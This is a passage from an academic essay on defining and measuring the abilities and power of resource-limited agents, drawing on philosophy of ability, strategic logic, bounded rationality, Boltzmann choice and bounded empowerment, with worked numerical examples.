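Jaster (2020), in *Agents' Abilities*, makes the choice of conditions part of the definition. On her view, an agent is able to do something if she does it in a sufficiently high proportion of the relevant possible situations in which she intends to do it. Jaster calls this proportion the modal success rate and distinguishes it from the agent's track record, which covers only actual attempts. If Nora tries the secret safe once and guesses right, her track record there is perfect, but her modal success rate is 1 in 10,000, provided the relevant situations include every code the machine might have chosen.

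The context determines which situations are relevant and what proportion is sufficient. At the sum safe, the rate is near 0 if Nora has a minute in the relevant situations, and near 1 if she has all afternoon. Jaster also treats the proportion, with some situations weighted more heavily than others, as the degree of the ability. Her view is therefore easy to adapt for measurement, because a measure can use the rate itself without a threshold. Heitzig and Potham's individual power, for example, combines an agent's chances of reaching many different goals.

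The rate is undefined when the agent could never form the intention, and Jaster concludes that the agent then lacks the ability. A coma patient can't raise her arm, given the coma, because she doesn't intend to raise it in any of the relevant situations. If we ignore the coma, she can. A measure of how well an agent would do if it pursued a goal needs a rule of this kind for goals that the agent could never pursue.

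Ignorance can also affect how an agent thinks of an action. Jaster imagines Klaus, who effortlessly plays a chord that he thinks of as "the cool chord". The chord is C minor, but Klaus believes that "C minor" is the name of D minor, so if he sets out to play C minor he plays D minor. To answer whether he is able to play C minor, Jaster distinguishes two readings of "intends to play C minor". On the de dicto reading, his intention must have the content "play C minor", and Klaus fails. On the de re reading, he need only intend to play the chord that is in fact C minor, and he succeeds.

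We can read Nora's intention to open the secret safe in the same two ways. Typing 4719 is in fact opening the safe, and she opens it in every situation where she intends to type 4719. So she is able to open it de re, which agrees with the capacity computed from the true state. But she is unable to open it de dicto, which agrees with her chance of success.

Klaus's case is also a problem for defining a goal as a set of states. "Play C minor" and "play the cool chord" pick out the same set, so they are the same goal $g$ in a policy $\pi(s,g)$, although Klaus acts differently depending on how he thinks of the chord. Anyone modelling his behaviour has to either distinguish goals by their descriptions or decide which description he has in mind.

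### Knowing how

Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argued in 2001 that you know how to do something when there is some way of doing it that you know is a way for you to do it. By this standard Nora knows how to open the known safe. She doesn't know how to open the secret safe, at least if "type the right code" is too empty to count as a way. She knows how to open the sum safe, because she knows that she can do the multiplication and type the marked digits, even though she can't do it in a minute.

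Nora is like a retired ski instructor who still knows how to ski and can teach it but is no longer physically able to ski (an example adapted from Stanley and Williamson). Philosophers who hold that know-how implies ability reply that it implies only being able to succeed in some relevant circumstances, and Nora would succeed if she had an hour. In 2024 Boylan suggested instead that claims about know-how have two readings, only one of which entails ability.

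Carlotta Pavese and Bob Beddor went further in 2023 and argued that a skill is itself a state of knowing certain propositions. The sum safe seems awkward for this view. Suppose Nora's brother learned multiplication from the same textbook but can finish the sum in 50 seconds, so he can open the safe and she can't. If he knows a shortcut that she doesn't, the difference between them is knowledge. But if he is just quicker at the same steps, it is hard to say which proposition he knows that she doesn't.

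### Knowing a winning strategy

Computer scientists have had to draw similar distinctions to check what the parts of a system can guarantee. Rajeev Alur, Thomas Henzinger and Orna Kupferman introduced alternating-time temporal logic in 1997. It has formulas that are true when an agent or group has a strategy that ensures a result whatever everyone else does. A strategy assigns an action to every state, and the agent always knows which state it is in.

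An early extension added formulas about knowledge but kept this idea of a strategy. Jamroga and Ågotnes illustrate the problem with a robber in front of a safe whose code only the banker knows. If he types the wrong code, the vault door shuts him in. Under the extended logic, he can still open the safe, because a suitable strategy exists: type 00000 if the code is 00000, 00001 if it is 00001, and so on. He can't follow this strategy, since the safe looks the same to him whatever the code is. Most later versions therefore allow only uniform strategies, which prescribe the same action in any two states that the agent can't tell apart.

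Uniformity isn't always enough. Once the banker has set the code to 23087 and gone to lunch, "type 23087" is a uniform strategy, and it works. The robber even knows that some strategy of this sort would work, but not which one. Jamroga and van der Hoek (2004) had already pointed out this difference between knowing that one has a suitable strategy and knowing the strategy itself. Let $q$ be the actual state, let $q' \sim q$ mean that the agent can't tell $q'$ from $q$, and let $\sigma$ stand for a uniform strategy. Then:

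- A winning strategy exists if $\exists \sigma$ such that $\sigma$ wins from $q$.
- The agent knows that one exists if $\forall q' \sim q\; \exists \sigma$ such that $\sigma$ wins from $q'$.
- The agent knows of one strategy that it wins if $\exists \sigma\; \forall q' \sim q$, $\sigma$ wins from $q'$.

An agent can know that a winning strategy exists even if it would need a different $\sigma$ for each state it might be in. To know how to win, it needs a single $\sigma$ that works in all of those states. Jamroga and Ågotnes consider this kind of ability particularly important and natural. Their example of a robber trying to open a safe gives a good reason to require more than the existence of a winning strategy. Before the banker sets the code, the robber has no uniform strategy that is sure to open the safe. As soon as the code is set, the robber "magically" has one, although he has learned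 nothing.

Under these definitions, an agent either knows how to win or doesn't. Neither a robber who faces two possible codes nor one who faces 100,000 knows how to win, although the first has a much better chance. A measure of power would need to add the probabilities back in.

At the secret safe, Nora knows that a winning strategy exists but not which one. At the sum safe, the logic gives the same result as the capacity computed with ideal reasoning. Every state that Nora can't rule out has the same numbers on the door and therefore the same code, so "type 4719" wins in all of them, and by the definition she knows how to win. Limiting the length of strategies would not change this, because "type 4719" is very short, even though it takes an hour to find.

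Another version of the logic assumes that an agent plays rationally, meaning that it never uses a strategy if another would win in all the same states and at least one more. *On the Relationship between Playing Rationally and Knowing how to Play* proves that a rational player knows that he will win exactly when he knows how to win. At the secret safe, all 10,000 codes are rational choices, because each would win in a state where the others lose. At the sum safe, only 4719 is rational, so Nora counts as irrational if she types any other code after spending her minute on the arithmetic.

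Jamroga and Ågotnes also discuss strategies that one party identifies and another carries out, as when a company hires consultants to work out a production plan that its staff can execute. A friend with a calculator who called out "4719" at the sum safe would seem to help Nora in the same way. But by the standard definition of knowledge, she already knew the code, so the friend would have told her nothing new.

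## How theories of bounded rationality describe a limited agent

Nora could work out the code to the sum safe, but not in the minute she has. Standard definitions of knowledge can't describe what she does with that minute. Theories of bounded rationality can, but they differ on what limits her, how she chooses, and what would count as a mistake. Anyone who wants a measure of power to reflect her limits has to choose among their answers.

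### Searching until something is good enough

In Simon's theory, the main limit is on search. Simon assumed that people often examine options one at a time and may not know all their options. The agent therefore sets an aspiration level, which is the least it would find satisfactory, and takes the first option that reaches it. Simon later called this satisficing. In his example, a man selling his house decides that $15,000 is acceptable, and he has to accept or refuse each offer before he sees the next.

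This rule can do almost as well as the best possible one. Suppose the seller gets one offer a day for three days, each equally likely to fall anywhere between $10,000 and $20,000, and has to take whatever comes on the third day. In an appendix, Simon derived the best acceptance price for each day, which equals the average the seller would get by refusing that day's offer and acting optimally afterwards. In this example, the best prices are $16,250 on the first day and $15,000 on the second. A seller who uses them gets $16,953 on average. One who accepts anything from $15,000 up on both days averages $16,875, which is $78 less. Holding out for $19,000 on both days lowers the average to $15,855.

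The seller needs to know the probabilities of all later offers to calculate the best prices. Simon thought a real seller would more likely start with a high price, watch the offers and adjust. More generally, he suggested that aspirations rise when satisfactory options are easy to find and fall when they are hard to find. Looking for a good move instead of the best one also makes chess more manageable. Simon estimated that eight moves by each side allow about $10^{24}$ legal variations. In two positions he tried, searching for clearly won positions left fewer than 100 lines to examine.

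By the standard of satisficing, a seller who accepts $16,000 the day before a $19,000 offer arrives has made no error, but he would make one by refusing a satisfactory offer. A measure of power based on satisficing would need to account for which options the agent considers, in what order, and how its aspirations change.

If a goal is a set of states, as in many measures of power, satisficing need not reduce an agent's chance of reaching it. Suppose the seller's goal is to get at least $18,000. If he refuses everything lower until the last day, his chance of success is $1 - 0.8^3 = 0.488$, and no strategy could do better with the same offers. If he lowers his minimum price to $16,000 on the second day, his chance falls to 0.456 because he sometimes settles for less than $18,000 too early. An agent can also fail because it never considers the option that would have worked.

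Miłkowski (2016), in *Models of Environment*, describes the structure of the environment as one of the most important factors in Simon's theory. Simon turned to it in a 1956 sequel, where he imagined an animal wandering along branching paths until it sees food. If each path splits into $d$ paths at every step and the animal sees $v$ steps ahead, each move reveals $d^v$ new places. If a fraction $p$ of places have food and the animal can go $H$ moves without eating, it starves before its next meal with probability

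$$(1-p)^{(H-v)\,d^v}.$$

With $p = 0.001$, $d = 2$, $v = 3$ and $H = 103$, this chance of starving is about 45%. Doubling the animal's range of sight reduces it to 0.2%, and making food ten times as common reduces it to 0.03%. The animal never compares two meals or plans a route, yet it almost always survives if its environment is rich enough. Its chance of reaching its goal of eating in time depends on both the animal and the environment, so a measure that left out either would be wrong.

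### Rules of thumb

A heuristic is a rule of thumb that uses only part of the available information. Psychologists disagree about whether heuristics mostly cause errors or mostly work well. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky emphasised the systematic errors, which they identified by comparing people's choices with those that would maximise expected utility. In their prospect theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, weigh losses more heavily than gains, and overweight small probabilities while underweighting large ones.

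In 1992, Tversky and Kahneman used people's choices between gambles to estimate that a loss counts 2.25 times as much as an equal gain. A 2024 meta-analysis by Brown and three colleagues found weaker loss aversion, with a mean ratio of 1.97 and a median of 1.69, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*. Other researchers have found no loss aversion in some settings, including some with small stakes.

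The difference between these estimates can affect measured power. Suppose a man needs $200 and can get it only through a coin toss that wins him $200 or loses him $100. An agent that cared only about the goal would accept the bet and succeed half the time. If the man weighs losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains, and we ignore the other parts of prospect theory, the possible loss feels like $225, so he refuses and has no chance of success. With the 2024 mean of 1.97, it feels like $197, so he accepts and his chance is one half.

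It's also unclear whether his refusal is an error. If he misjudges how bad the loss would be, his mistake keeps him from his goal. But he may simply dislike losing money, which gives him a second goal that conflicts with the first. Similarly, on one view, people who overweight small chances misjudge them, while on another, they know the true chances and prefer to act as if they were different. A measure that takes the man's choices as given gives the same low chance in all of these cases.

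The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues emphasise how well heuristics work in suitable environments, which they call ecological rationality. In an early example from 1979, Robin Dawes predicted that couples were unhappily married if they fought more often than they made love. The rule was right about 28 of 30 happy couples and all 12 unhappy ones. It gave the two activities equal weight, whereas a more elaborate model would have estimated a weight for each.

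Gigerenzer's group later compared tallying, which counts the signs for and against a prediction with equal weight, with linear regression, which estimates the weights from data. Tallying often predicted new cases better when the samples were small. To see how this can happen, suppose the true weight of a sign is 1.2. Tallying always uses 1, so its squared error is $0.2^2 = 0.04$, however much data there is. Suppose regression estimates the weight correctly on average, but with an average squared error of $1/n$ from $n$ cases. Regression's error falls below 0.04 only with more than 25 cases, so tallying is more accurate with fewer than 25.

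This argument doesn't transfer directly to measures of power, because it depends on squared error. When an agent either reaches a goal or doesn't, a near miss is as bad as a wide one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that bias and variance then combine differently, so the rule with the smaller squared error may not reach the goal more often.

The ecological view treats an error as a mismatch between a rule and the environment where the agent uses it. No simple rule does well everywhere. A 2016 comparison across many data sets found that none of the simple linear models predicted well on all of them, although at least one predicted well on almost every data set. To measure the power of an agent that relies on heuristics, a researcher would therefore need to know which rule the agent uses for each goal and run that rule in the agent's own environment.

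### The best program for a given machine

Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian took a different approach in 1995. They asked which program would make a given machine perform best, and called an agent that runs this program boundedly optimal. If $L_M$ is the set of programs that machine $M$ can run, and $V(l, M, E)$ is the average result of running program $l$ on $M$ in a class of environments $E$, the best program is

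$$l^* = \arg\max_{l \in L_M} V(l, M, E).$$

The machine's speed and memory are limited, but the choice of program is not. An error is therefore a departure from the best program for that machine, so an agent that runs the best program makes no error even if it takes a bad action.

This definition can deal with the sum safe because $V$ averages over a class of environments. The program "type 4719" is short, runs in a second and opens this safe, but only by coincidence. If $E$ contains many sum safes with different multiplications and equally common codes, the program opens only 1 in 10,000 of them. If the best Nora can do in a minute is work out one digit and guess the rest, her score for the sum safe is 0.001, while her quicker brother scores 1.

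Bounded optimality gives different scores to people who multiply at different speeds, which the logic of knowledge could not do. However, the researcher has to choose $E$, and the scores depend on that choice. If $E$ contained only safes with the code 4719, the short program would be best again, and Nora would score 1 without doing any arithmetic.

Resource rationality, which Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths set out in 2020, applies a similar idea to human psychology and includes a cost for thinking. In its simplest form, the agent uses the mental procedure $h$ with the highest value of

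$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid h] - \mathbb{E}[\text{cost of running } h].$$

From this point of view, a heuristic may be the best method for a slow thinker. If Nora had all afternoon but the safe contained $30 and she valued an hour of her time at $40, she would do better to guess and leave. She would almost certainly fail to open it, but only because the effort wasn't worth it to her. A measure of what she is able to do should be based on how she would act if opening the safe were her goal, and would have to leave out the value of her time or treat it as part of the goal.

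### Choice as a channel of limited capacity

Information theory can describe an agent's limits without specifying a machine or a program. In 2003, the economist Christopher Sims proposed the theory of rational inattention, in which people can take in only so much information about the economy per unit of time and have to choose what to attend to. *Choice at Finite Capacity* (Bhandari, 2026) writes the limit as $I(X;\hat X) \le C$, where $X$ is the true situation, $\hat X$ is the agent's internal picture of it, and $C$ is a number of bits. A shopper with a small $C$ might notice that food has become more expensive but not which brands have.

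Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun developed a related account in which the limit applies to the choice itself. The agent starts with a default policy $p_0$, which gives the probability of each action if it doesn't think at all. Thinking moves it to a new policy $p$, and the cost depends on how far $p$ is from $p_0$. The usual measure of this distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D(p \,\|\, p_0) = \sum_a p(a) \ln \frac{p(a)}{p_0(a)},$$

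which is zero when the two policies are the same. With the natural logarithm the result is in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. If $U(a)$ is the expected utility of action $a$ and a nat costs $1/\beta$ units of utility, the agent maximises

$$J(p) = \sum_a p(a)\,U(a) - \frac{1}{\beta} \sum_a p(a) \ln \frac{p(a)}{p_0(a)} .$$

The probabilities have to add up to 1, so we add a multiplier $\nu$ for this condition. At the maximum, a small change in any one probability makes no difference, which means that for every action

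$$U(a) - \frac{1}{\beta}\left(\ln \frac{p(a)}{p_0(a)} + 1\right) - \nu = 0 .$$

Solving for the logarithm gives

$$\ln \frac{p(a)}{p_0(a)} = \beta U(a) - 1 - \beta\nu ,$$

and taking the exponential of both sides gives

$$p(a) = p_0(a)\, e^{\beta U(a)}\, e^{-1-\beta\nu} .$$

The last factor is the same for every action, so its only effect is to make the probabilities add up to 1. We can replace it with $1/Z$:

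$$p(a) = \frac{p_0(a)\, e^{\beta U(a)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_b p_0(b)\, e^{\beta U(b)} .$$

This is Boltzmann choice. It is the only maximum, because the first term of $J$ is linear in $p$ and the divergence is strictly convex.

The parameter $\beta$ expresses how cheap thinking is. As $\beta$ approaches 0, every factor $e^{\beta U(a)}$ approaches 1 and the agent returns to its default, which is pure habit. If the default gives every action the same probability, habit amounts to random choice. To see what happens as $\beta$ grows, compare two actions:

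$$\frac{p(a)}{p(b)} = \frac{p_0(a)}{p_0(b)}\, e^{\beta\,(U(a)-U(b))} .$$

If $a$ is better than $b$, this ratio grows without bound, so in the limit the agent always takes the best action, provided that its default gives that action nonzero probability.

Suppose a commuter wants to be at work by nine. His chance of arriving on time is 0.5 by car, 0.6 by bus and 0.9 by train. By habit he takes the car 70% of the time, the bus 20% and the train 10%. If his utility is 1 for arriving on time and 0 otherwise, $U(a)$ is this chance for each option $a$. With $\beta = 5$, the weights $p_0(a)\,e^{\beta U(a)}$ are $0.7e^{2.5} \approx 8.53$ for the car, $0.2e^{3} \approx 4.02$ for the bus and $0.1e^{4.5} \approx 9.00$ for the train. Dividing each weight by their sum, 21.55, gives the second row of the table.

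| $\beta$ | Car | Bus | Train | Chance of being on time | Information used (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.700 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.56 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.396 | 0.186 | 0.418 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 0.104 | 0.081 | 0.814 | 0.83 | 2.07 |
| 20 | 0.002 | 0.005 | 0.993 | 0.90 | 3.24 |
| Infinite | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.90 | 3.32 |

The first half bit raises his chance of being on time by 13 percentage points. Roughly the last bit, from $\beta = 10$ to $\beta = 20$, adds only about 6. A commuter who takes the car on a given morning has made no error by this theory's standard, as long as he takes it no more often than the formula prescribes.

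A theory can set a firm limit on information instead of penalizing its use. *Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints* (Gottwald and Braun, 2018) shows that the two approaches are equivalent, because a cap on the average divergence leads to the same choices as a penalty with a suitable $\beta$. A measure of power could therefore still take a maximum, but only over policies within the cap.

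Boltzmann choice also separates the two kinds of difficulty that Nora faces. At the secret safe, every code has the same expected utility of 1/10,000 given what she knows, so the exponential factors cancel and she can only guess, whatever her $\beta$. At the sum safe, the right code has a utility of 1 and the others 0. If her default is to guess, she types the right code with probability

$$\frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta} + 9{,}999} .$$

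This is 1 in 1,000 when $\beta$ is about 2.3, and almost 1 when $\beta$ is 20. The theory represents her ignorance in $U$ and her lack of time in $\beta$, but it doesn't explain why a minute of her arithmetic should correspond to a $\beta$ of 2.3. A researcher would have to estimate that value from how she performs.

### How a satisficer can produce Boltzmann choice

The formula looks harder to calculate than a simple maximum, and a commuter surely doesn't calculate exponentials to make a choice. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) describes a procedure that makes the same choices without calculating $Z$. The agent draws an option at random from its default and accepts it with probability $e^{\beta(U(a)-U^*)}$, where $U^*$ is a target at least as high as the best available utility. If it rejects the option, it draws again.

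This is satisficing with a random standard. With a target of 0.9 and $\beta = 5$, the commuter always accepts the train when it comes to mind, and accepts the car with probability $e^{-2} \approx 0.14$. He considers 4.2 options on average, counting repeats. With $\beta = 20$, he considers 9.9. If he doesn't know that 0.9 is the best available and sets his target at 1, he chooses each option with the same probability as before but considers more options first, 6.9 on average at $\beta = 5$.

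Ortega and colleagues also simulated a choice among a million policies. As $\beta$ rose, the amount of searching grew roughly in proportion, but each further increase in searching improved the result less. They note that adding more policies wouldn't change performance if good ones stayed equally common. A perfect chooser would have to examine every policy. But the procedure assumes that the agent learns an option's utility as soon as it draws that option. In chess, working out how good a move is can take most of the computation.

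### Which default, and whose costs

The results depend heavily on the default. Suppose a second commuter has the same $\beta$ of 5 but usually takes the train, with default probabilities of 0.1 for the car, 0.2 for the bus and 0.7 for the train. Her chance of being on time is 0.88, compared with 0.69 for the first commuter. Both commuters can think equally well and have the same transport options, so the difference comes from her better habit.

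A theory can avoid an arbitrary default by using the best one, which Gottwald and Braun show is the agent's average behaviour across the situations it meets. The average information processing needed to depart from this default then equals the mutual information between situation and action, so the measure counts only the processing used to adapt actions to the situation. Bhandari also uses the agent's average behaviour as the default when the agent faces many situations.

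This answers the objection but raises a similar one about the situations. If every morning were like the one in the example, the best default would be to take the train every day, and the commuter would choose perfectly at any $\beta$ without departing from his default. His limits matter only if the best choice varies, for instance because train workers sometimes strike. A researcher therefore has to specify how often each situation occurs, much as bounded optimality requires specifying a class of environments. Using the best default also credits the agent with good habits it may not have.

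It is equally hard to say which costs belong to the agent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lewis, Howes and Singh count the cost of running the best program as a limit on behaviour, but treat memory limits as part of the environment. Anderson and Schooler count memory limits as limits on behaviour. If Nora can't do the multiplication without paper, one could say that her memory is poor or that the room lacks a notepad. To compare two people fairly, a researcher would have to separate the agent from the environment in the same way for both.

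Simon's more basic objection was that an agent generally doesn't know how much time and effort searching takes. If this were known, we could work out how long it's best to search, and judge how rational an agent is by how close it comes to that. He wanted a theory of what an agent should do when it doesn't know.

### Is the limited problem harder than the original?

In 1967 the statistician Leonard Savage considered a person who has to bet on a remote digit of $\pi$. By the usual theory of probability, she should work out the digit, since it follows from what she knows, even if the calculation costs more than the prize. Savage wanted the theory to allow for this cost, but suspected that doing so would lead to a paradox.

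Ortega and colleagues make a related argument against agents that reason about their own costs. If an agent subtracts the cost $C$ of evaluating a policy from its utility $U$, its new problem is to find the policy with the highest $U - C$. Solving that problem also takes effort, and accounting for that effort creates a third problem, and so on. Each problem is typically harder than the one before it.

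One solution is to suppose that the agent never tries to balance utility against effort. It works on its original goal until it runs out of time, at a moment it can't predict, and acts on the best plan it has so far. An outside observer can still describe that plan as a good trade-off between utility and effort.

Supporters of bounded optimality can reply that someone or something other than the agent solved the problem. An engineer may have chosen the program, or evolution and learning may have shaped it. The evidence that people perform close to the optimum comes mainly from tasks they practise constantly, such as perception and the control of movement. It gives less reason to expect Nora to use her minute well on a kind of safe she has never seen.

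The regress matters less for a measure of power, because the researcher has to find the maximum instead of the agent. But this is the harder problem, since there are $2^{1000}$, or about $10^{301}$, programs of 1,000 bits, compared with the $10^{24}$ variations Simon estimated for eight moves by each player in chess. Boltzmann choice is much easier, because the researcher can calculate the answer directly from the formula once the utilities are known.

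### Restricting the maximum or simulating the agent

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* distinguishes theories that change the standard of rationality to fit an agent's limits from theories that use those limits to show that the agent can't meet the standard. Bounded optimality, resource rationality and the information-theoretic accounts change the standard. They define a limited agent as one that does the best it can within its limits, so a measure of power can keep its maximum and restrict it:

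$$\max_{\pi \in \Pi_a} \Pr(g \mid s, \pi),$$

where $\Pi_a$ is the set of policies that agent $a$ could run. Satisficing and heuristics are procedures, and nothing in their definition guarantees that the agent uses a good one. The natural measure is then the agent's actual chance of success, $\Pr(g \mid s, \pi_a)$, and a researcher has to find the policy $\pi_a$ by observing or simulating the agent.

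At the sum safe, Nora's restricted maximum is a chance of 1 in 1,000. But if she starts the multiplication at the wrong end, runs out of time before finding any of the four digits, and guesses, her actual chance is 1 in 10,000. The restricted maximum is higher because it is based on a better plan that she could have followed but didn't.

Economists have often ignored this difference. Milton Friedman defended models in which people behave as if they maximised utility, whether or not they actually do the calculation. Simon observed in *From substantive to procedural rationality* that economists and psychologists both study rational behaviour but have rarely exchanged theories or findings. An as-if model can predict what people buy without describing how they think, but a measure of power must also cover goals that a person has never pursued, for which there are no past choices to fit a model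 to.

Bhandari gives a further reason not to infer good choices from orderly behaviour. Economists treat certain regularities in demand as signs that a consumer is maximising utility. One is that she buys less of a good when its price rises and she receives enough money to make up for the increase. Bhandari proves that a version of this regularity holds on average for any consumer who follows Boltzmann choice and whose budget limits her spending. The proof works for any values in place of $U$, including values unrelated to what she wants. Her purchases could therefore respond to prices as the theory of rational demand predicts, even if she almost never got what she wanted.

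## Measuring what the best feasible strategy can achieve

A restricted maximum, taken only over the set $\Pi_a$ of strategies that agent $a$ could run, works for other measures of power besides the chance of reaching a goal. Let $F(s,\pi)$ be whatever the measure counts when the agent follows strategy $\pi$ from state $s$, such as the information that its actions carry. Its power is then

$$P(s,a) = \max_{\pi \in \Pi_a} F(s,\pi).$$

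Under this definition, gaining strategies never lowers an agent's power. If $\Pi_a \subseteq \Pi_b$ and $\pi^*$ is the best strategy in $\Pi_a$, then $\pi^*$ is also in $\Pi_b$, so

$$\max_{\pi \in \Pi_b} F(s,\pi) \;\ge\; F(s,\pi^*) \;=\; \max_{\pi \in \Pi_a} F(s,\pi).$$

Abel and colleagues point out that limits on an agent's memory, computing or actions can shrink its set of feasible strategies and so reduce the agent's empowerment. However, the proof assumes that the environment stays the same. If other people notice that an agent has gained strategies and change their behaviour, $F$ changes, and the agent's power can fall.

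### Remembering only a few plans

Ordinary empowerment covers every possible sequence of actions. In *Impoverished Empowerment*, Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv (2011) doubted that any organism could search them all. They let an agent examine every short sequence in its working memory but keep only a fixed number in long-term memory. The agent moves on a grid like the one Klyubin and colleagues used, except that here it can't choose to stay put.

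The method first runs the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm on all sequences of a given length. The information bottleneck then groups sequences with similar results, one group for each place in memory, preserving as much information as it can about where the agent ends up. From each group, the agent keeps the sequence that most clearly belongs to it.

With three steps, there were 64 sequences and 16 possible final cells. An agent with room for 16 sequences, or 4 bits, kept one for each cell, so it could still reach every cell without the other 48. When Anthony and colleagues reduced the memory to 12 sequences, the agent gave up the four cells it could reach in the most ways. With six steps and room for only four of the 4,096 sequences, it typically kept four that each led to a cell no other sequence could reach.

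This preference for hard-to-reach cells comes from the selection method, not the maximum. When actions have predictable results, any four sequences that end in different cells carry 2 bits. With noise, the choice of sequences also affects the maximum. In a four-room layout without noise, the four sequences the agent kept did not always lead to different rooms. When each action had a 5% chance of being random, the agent chose destinations further apart, which it was less likely to reach by mistake. Some of its sequences included a push against a wall on the way through a doorway.

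A strict memory limit can also hide differences between situations. On Klyubin and colleagues' grid, the agent's two-step empowerment was 3.70 bits in the open and 2.58 in a corner. If the agent can remember only four action sequences, it scores 2 bits in both places. With eight, it scores 3 bits in the open and still 2.58 in the corner. The extra space raises the agent's measured power only if the agent can remember enough sequences to use it.

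Keeping only a few sequences at each stage made much longer plans manageable. To plan 15 steps, the agent searched all 1,024 sequences of five steps and kept 16. It then extended each of those by every possible five steps, kept 16 of the results, and did the same once more. It examined 33,792 sequences, compared with more than a billion possible sequences of 15 steps. The final plans took it far out in each compass direction and to more than half of eight further corners. However, the agent will never find a distant door if the only way there begins with a sequence it drops after five steps.

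Anthony and colleagues used this method to select useful plans, but gave up using it to score states. Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv later added a "soft horizon" in *General Self-Motivation and Strategy Identification* (2014). This was a rough prediction of what the agent could still do after its plan ended. They described the two restrictions together as a bounded-rationality constraint on empowerment, and tested them in a box-pushing puzzle and a game like Pac-Man.

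### Carrying a goal into action

An agent may have every plan available and still fail to match its plan to its goal. Suppose a warehouse has 1,024 shelves with a different item on each, and all items are equally likely to be ordered. A picker reads an order at the desk, writes himself a slip, and fetches one item. Identifying a shelf takes $\log_2 1{,}024 = 10$ binary digits, but the slip has room for only five. Five digits allow 32 different slips, so he can fetch at most 32 different items and get at most 1 order in 32 right, or about 3%.

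He can do far better if the limit applies only to the average amount of information. Let $G$ be the item ordered, $A$ the item he fetches, and $p$ the proportion of orders he gets right, and suppose that $I(G;A)$ must not exceed 5 bits. Someone who sees only what he fetched is unsure whether it was right, which is an uncertainty of $h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$. If it was wrong, which happens with probability $1-p$, the order was for one of 1,023 other items. Therefore

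$$H(G \mid A) \le h(p) + (1-p)\log_2 1{,}023 .$$

Since $H(G)$ is 10 bits and mutual information is $H(G) - H(G \mid A)$, the best hit rate satisfies

$$10 - h(p) - (1-p)\log_2 1{,}023 = 5 ,$$

which gives $p \approx 0.597$. The picker achieves this rate if he spreads his mistakes evenly over the other items, which is Boltzmann choice with a uniform default and a $\beta$ of about 7.3.

To get close to 60% with written slips, the picker would have to write one long slip for a large pile of orders, averaging five digits per order. The obvious method is to write the full shelf number for every second order and guess the rest, which gets half of them right. Claude Shannon's rate-distortion theory shows that there are better codes, whose accuracy approaches 59.7% as the pile grows. The obvious method wastes space because the slip also shows which orders the picker will get right, which he doesn't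 need to know to fetch them.

A limit of five bits can mean a success rate of 3% if it applies to each decision, or 60% if it applies to the average. Anthony and colleagues limit the number of plans, which is the stricter version.

The limit can also disappear altogether if we take a separate maximum for each goal. "Go to shelf 417 whatever the order" requires no information from the order, and it always works if the order is for the item on shelf 417. Each of the 1,024 items has a rule like this, so the picker's best feasible chance is 1 for every item. He runs into the limit only if a single rule has to cover whichever order arrives. If $\pi$ is a rule that may depend on the goal, then

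$$\max_{\pi \in \Pi_a} \sum_g \Pr(g)\,\Pr(g \mid s,\pi) \;\le\; \sum_g \Pr(g) \max_{\pi \in \Pi_a} \Pr(g \mid s,\pi).$$

In the warehouse, the left side is about 0.6 under the average limit, and the right side is 1. The left side seems the better measure for an agent whose goals keep changing, while the right side may suit one that can spend years preparing for a single goal.

### The narrower of two channels

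The world limits the picker as well. If the warehouse stocked only eight items, what he brought back could carry at most 3 bits about the order, however good his slips were. More generally, consider one step from a fixed state, and let $S'$ be the outcome. The goal affects the outcome only through the action, so $I(G;S' \mid A) = 0$. We can split the information that $A$ and $S'$ together carry about $G$ in two ways:

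$$I(G;A) + I(G;S' \mid A) = I(G;S') + I(G;A \mid S').$$

The second term is zero and the last can't be negative, so $I(G;S') \le I(G;A)$. Splitting the information that $G$ and $A$ carry about $S'$ shows in the same way that $I(G;S') \le I(A;S')$. If $C_a$ is the most information that the agent can carry from its goals to its actions, and $\mathcal{E}(s)$ is its empowerment, then

$$I(G;S') \le \min\{C_a,\ \mathcal{E}(s)\}.$$

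Raising the larger of the two does not raise this bound. A picker limited to 5 bits gains nothing if the warehouse grows from 1,024 items to 2,048. If the warehouse has only eight items, a longer slip does not help him either.

The true figure can be lower than either limit. When the woman's hand slips one time in ten, her intention and the lever's position share 0.53 bits of information. If faulty wiring also reverses the lamp one time in ten, the lever and the lamp share 0.53 bits too. The lamp then ends up opposite to what she wanted 18% of the time, so her intention and the lamp share only 0.32 bits.

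Small amounts of information can add up over several steps. If the way to the shelves has ten forks and the picker can take in one bit at each, he can reach any of the 1,024 shelves. In *A space of goals*, Archer, Catenacci Volpi and colleagues (2021) measured how far an agent is from a goal on such a journey by combining the number of steps with the information it has to process. An agent that always heads north, for instance, doesn't need to check where it is. As information is given more weight, distances differ more from those on the map, and a long, simple route can become better than a short, complicated one.

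Suppose a visitor can reach a market in ten minutes through alleys with eight turnings, each left or right, or in twenty minutes by a ring road. If he can remember only three turnings and has to guess the other five, he has a 1 in 32 chance of taking the right route through the alleys, so he does better on the ring road. But if the market closes in fifteen minutes, the ring road is too slow, and his best feasible chance of arriving in time is 1 in 32. Someone who could remember all eight turnings would be sure of arriving in time.

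Like Gottwald and Braun, Archer and colleagues use the agent's own average behaviour as the default. If an agent's goals always lie to the north or east, and it moves in those two directions equally often, a default that gave all four directions the same probability would add 1 bit per step to the measured deviation just because the agent never goes south or west.

### Short lists of rules

It is hard to judge from a number of bits whether a person could follow a plan. Jamroga, Malvone and Murano (2019), in *Natural Strategic Ability*, measure the length of the instructions instead. They represent a strategy as an ordered list of rules, each with a condition and an action, and the agent follows the first rule whose condition holds. Their main example is a badly programmed ticket machine with 11 states, which shows an error if the customer pays before selecting a ticket. Five rules are enough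 to get a ticket:

- If you have paid, wait.
- If you have the ticket, wait.
- If there is an error, wait.
- If you have selected a ticket, pay.
- Otherwise, select a ticket.

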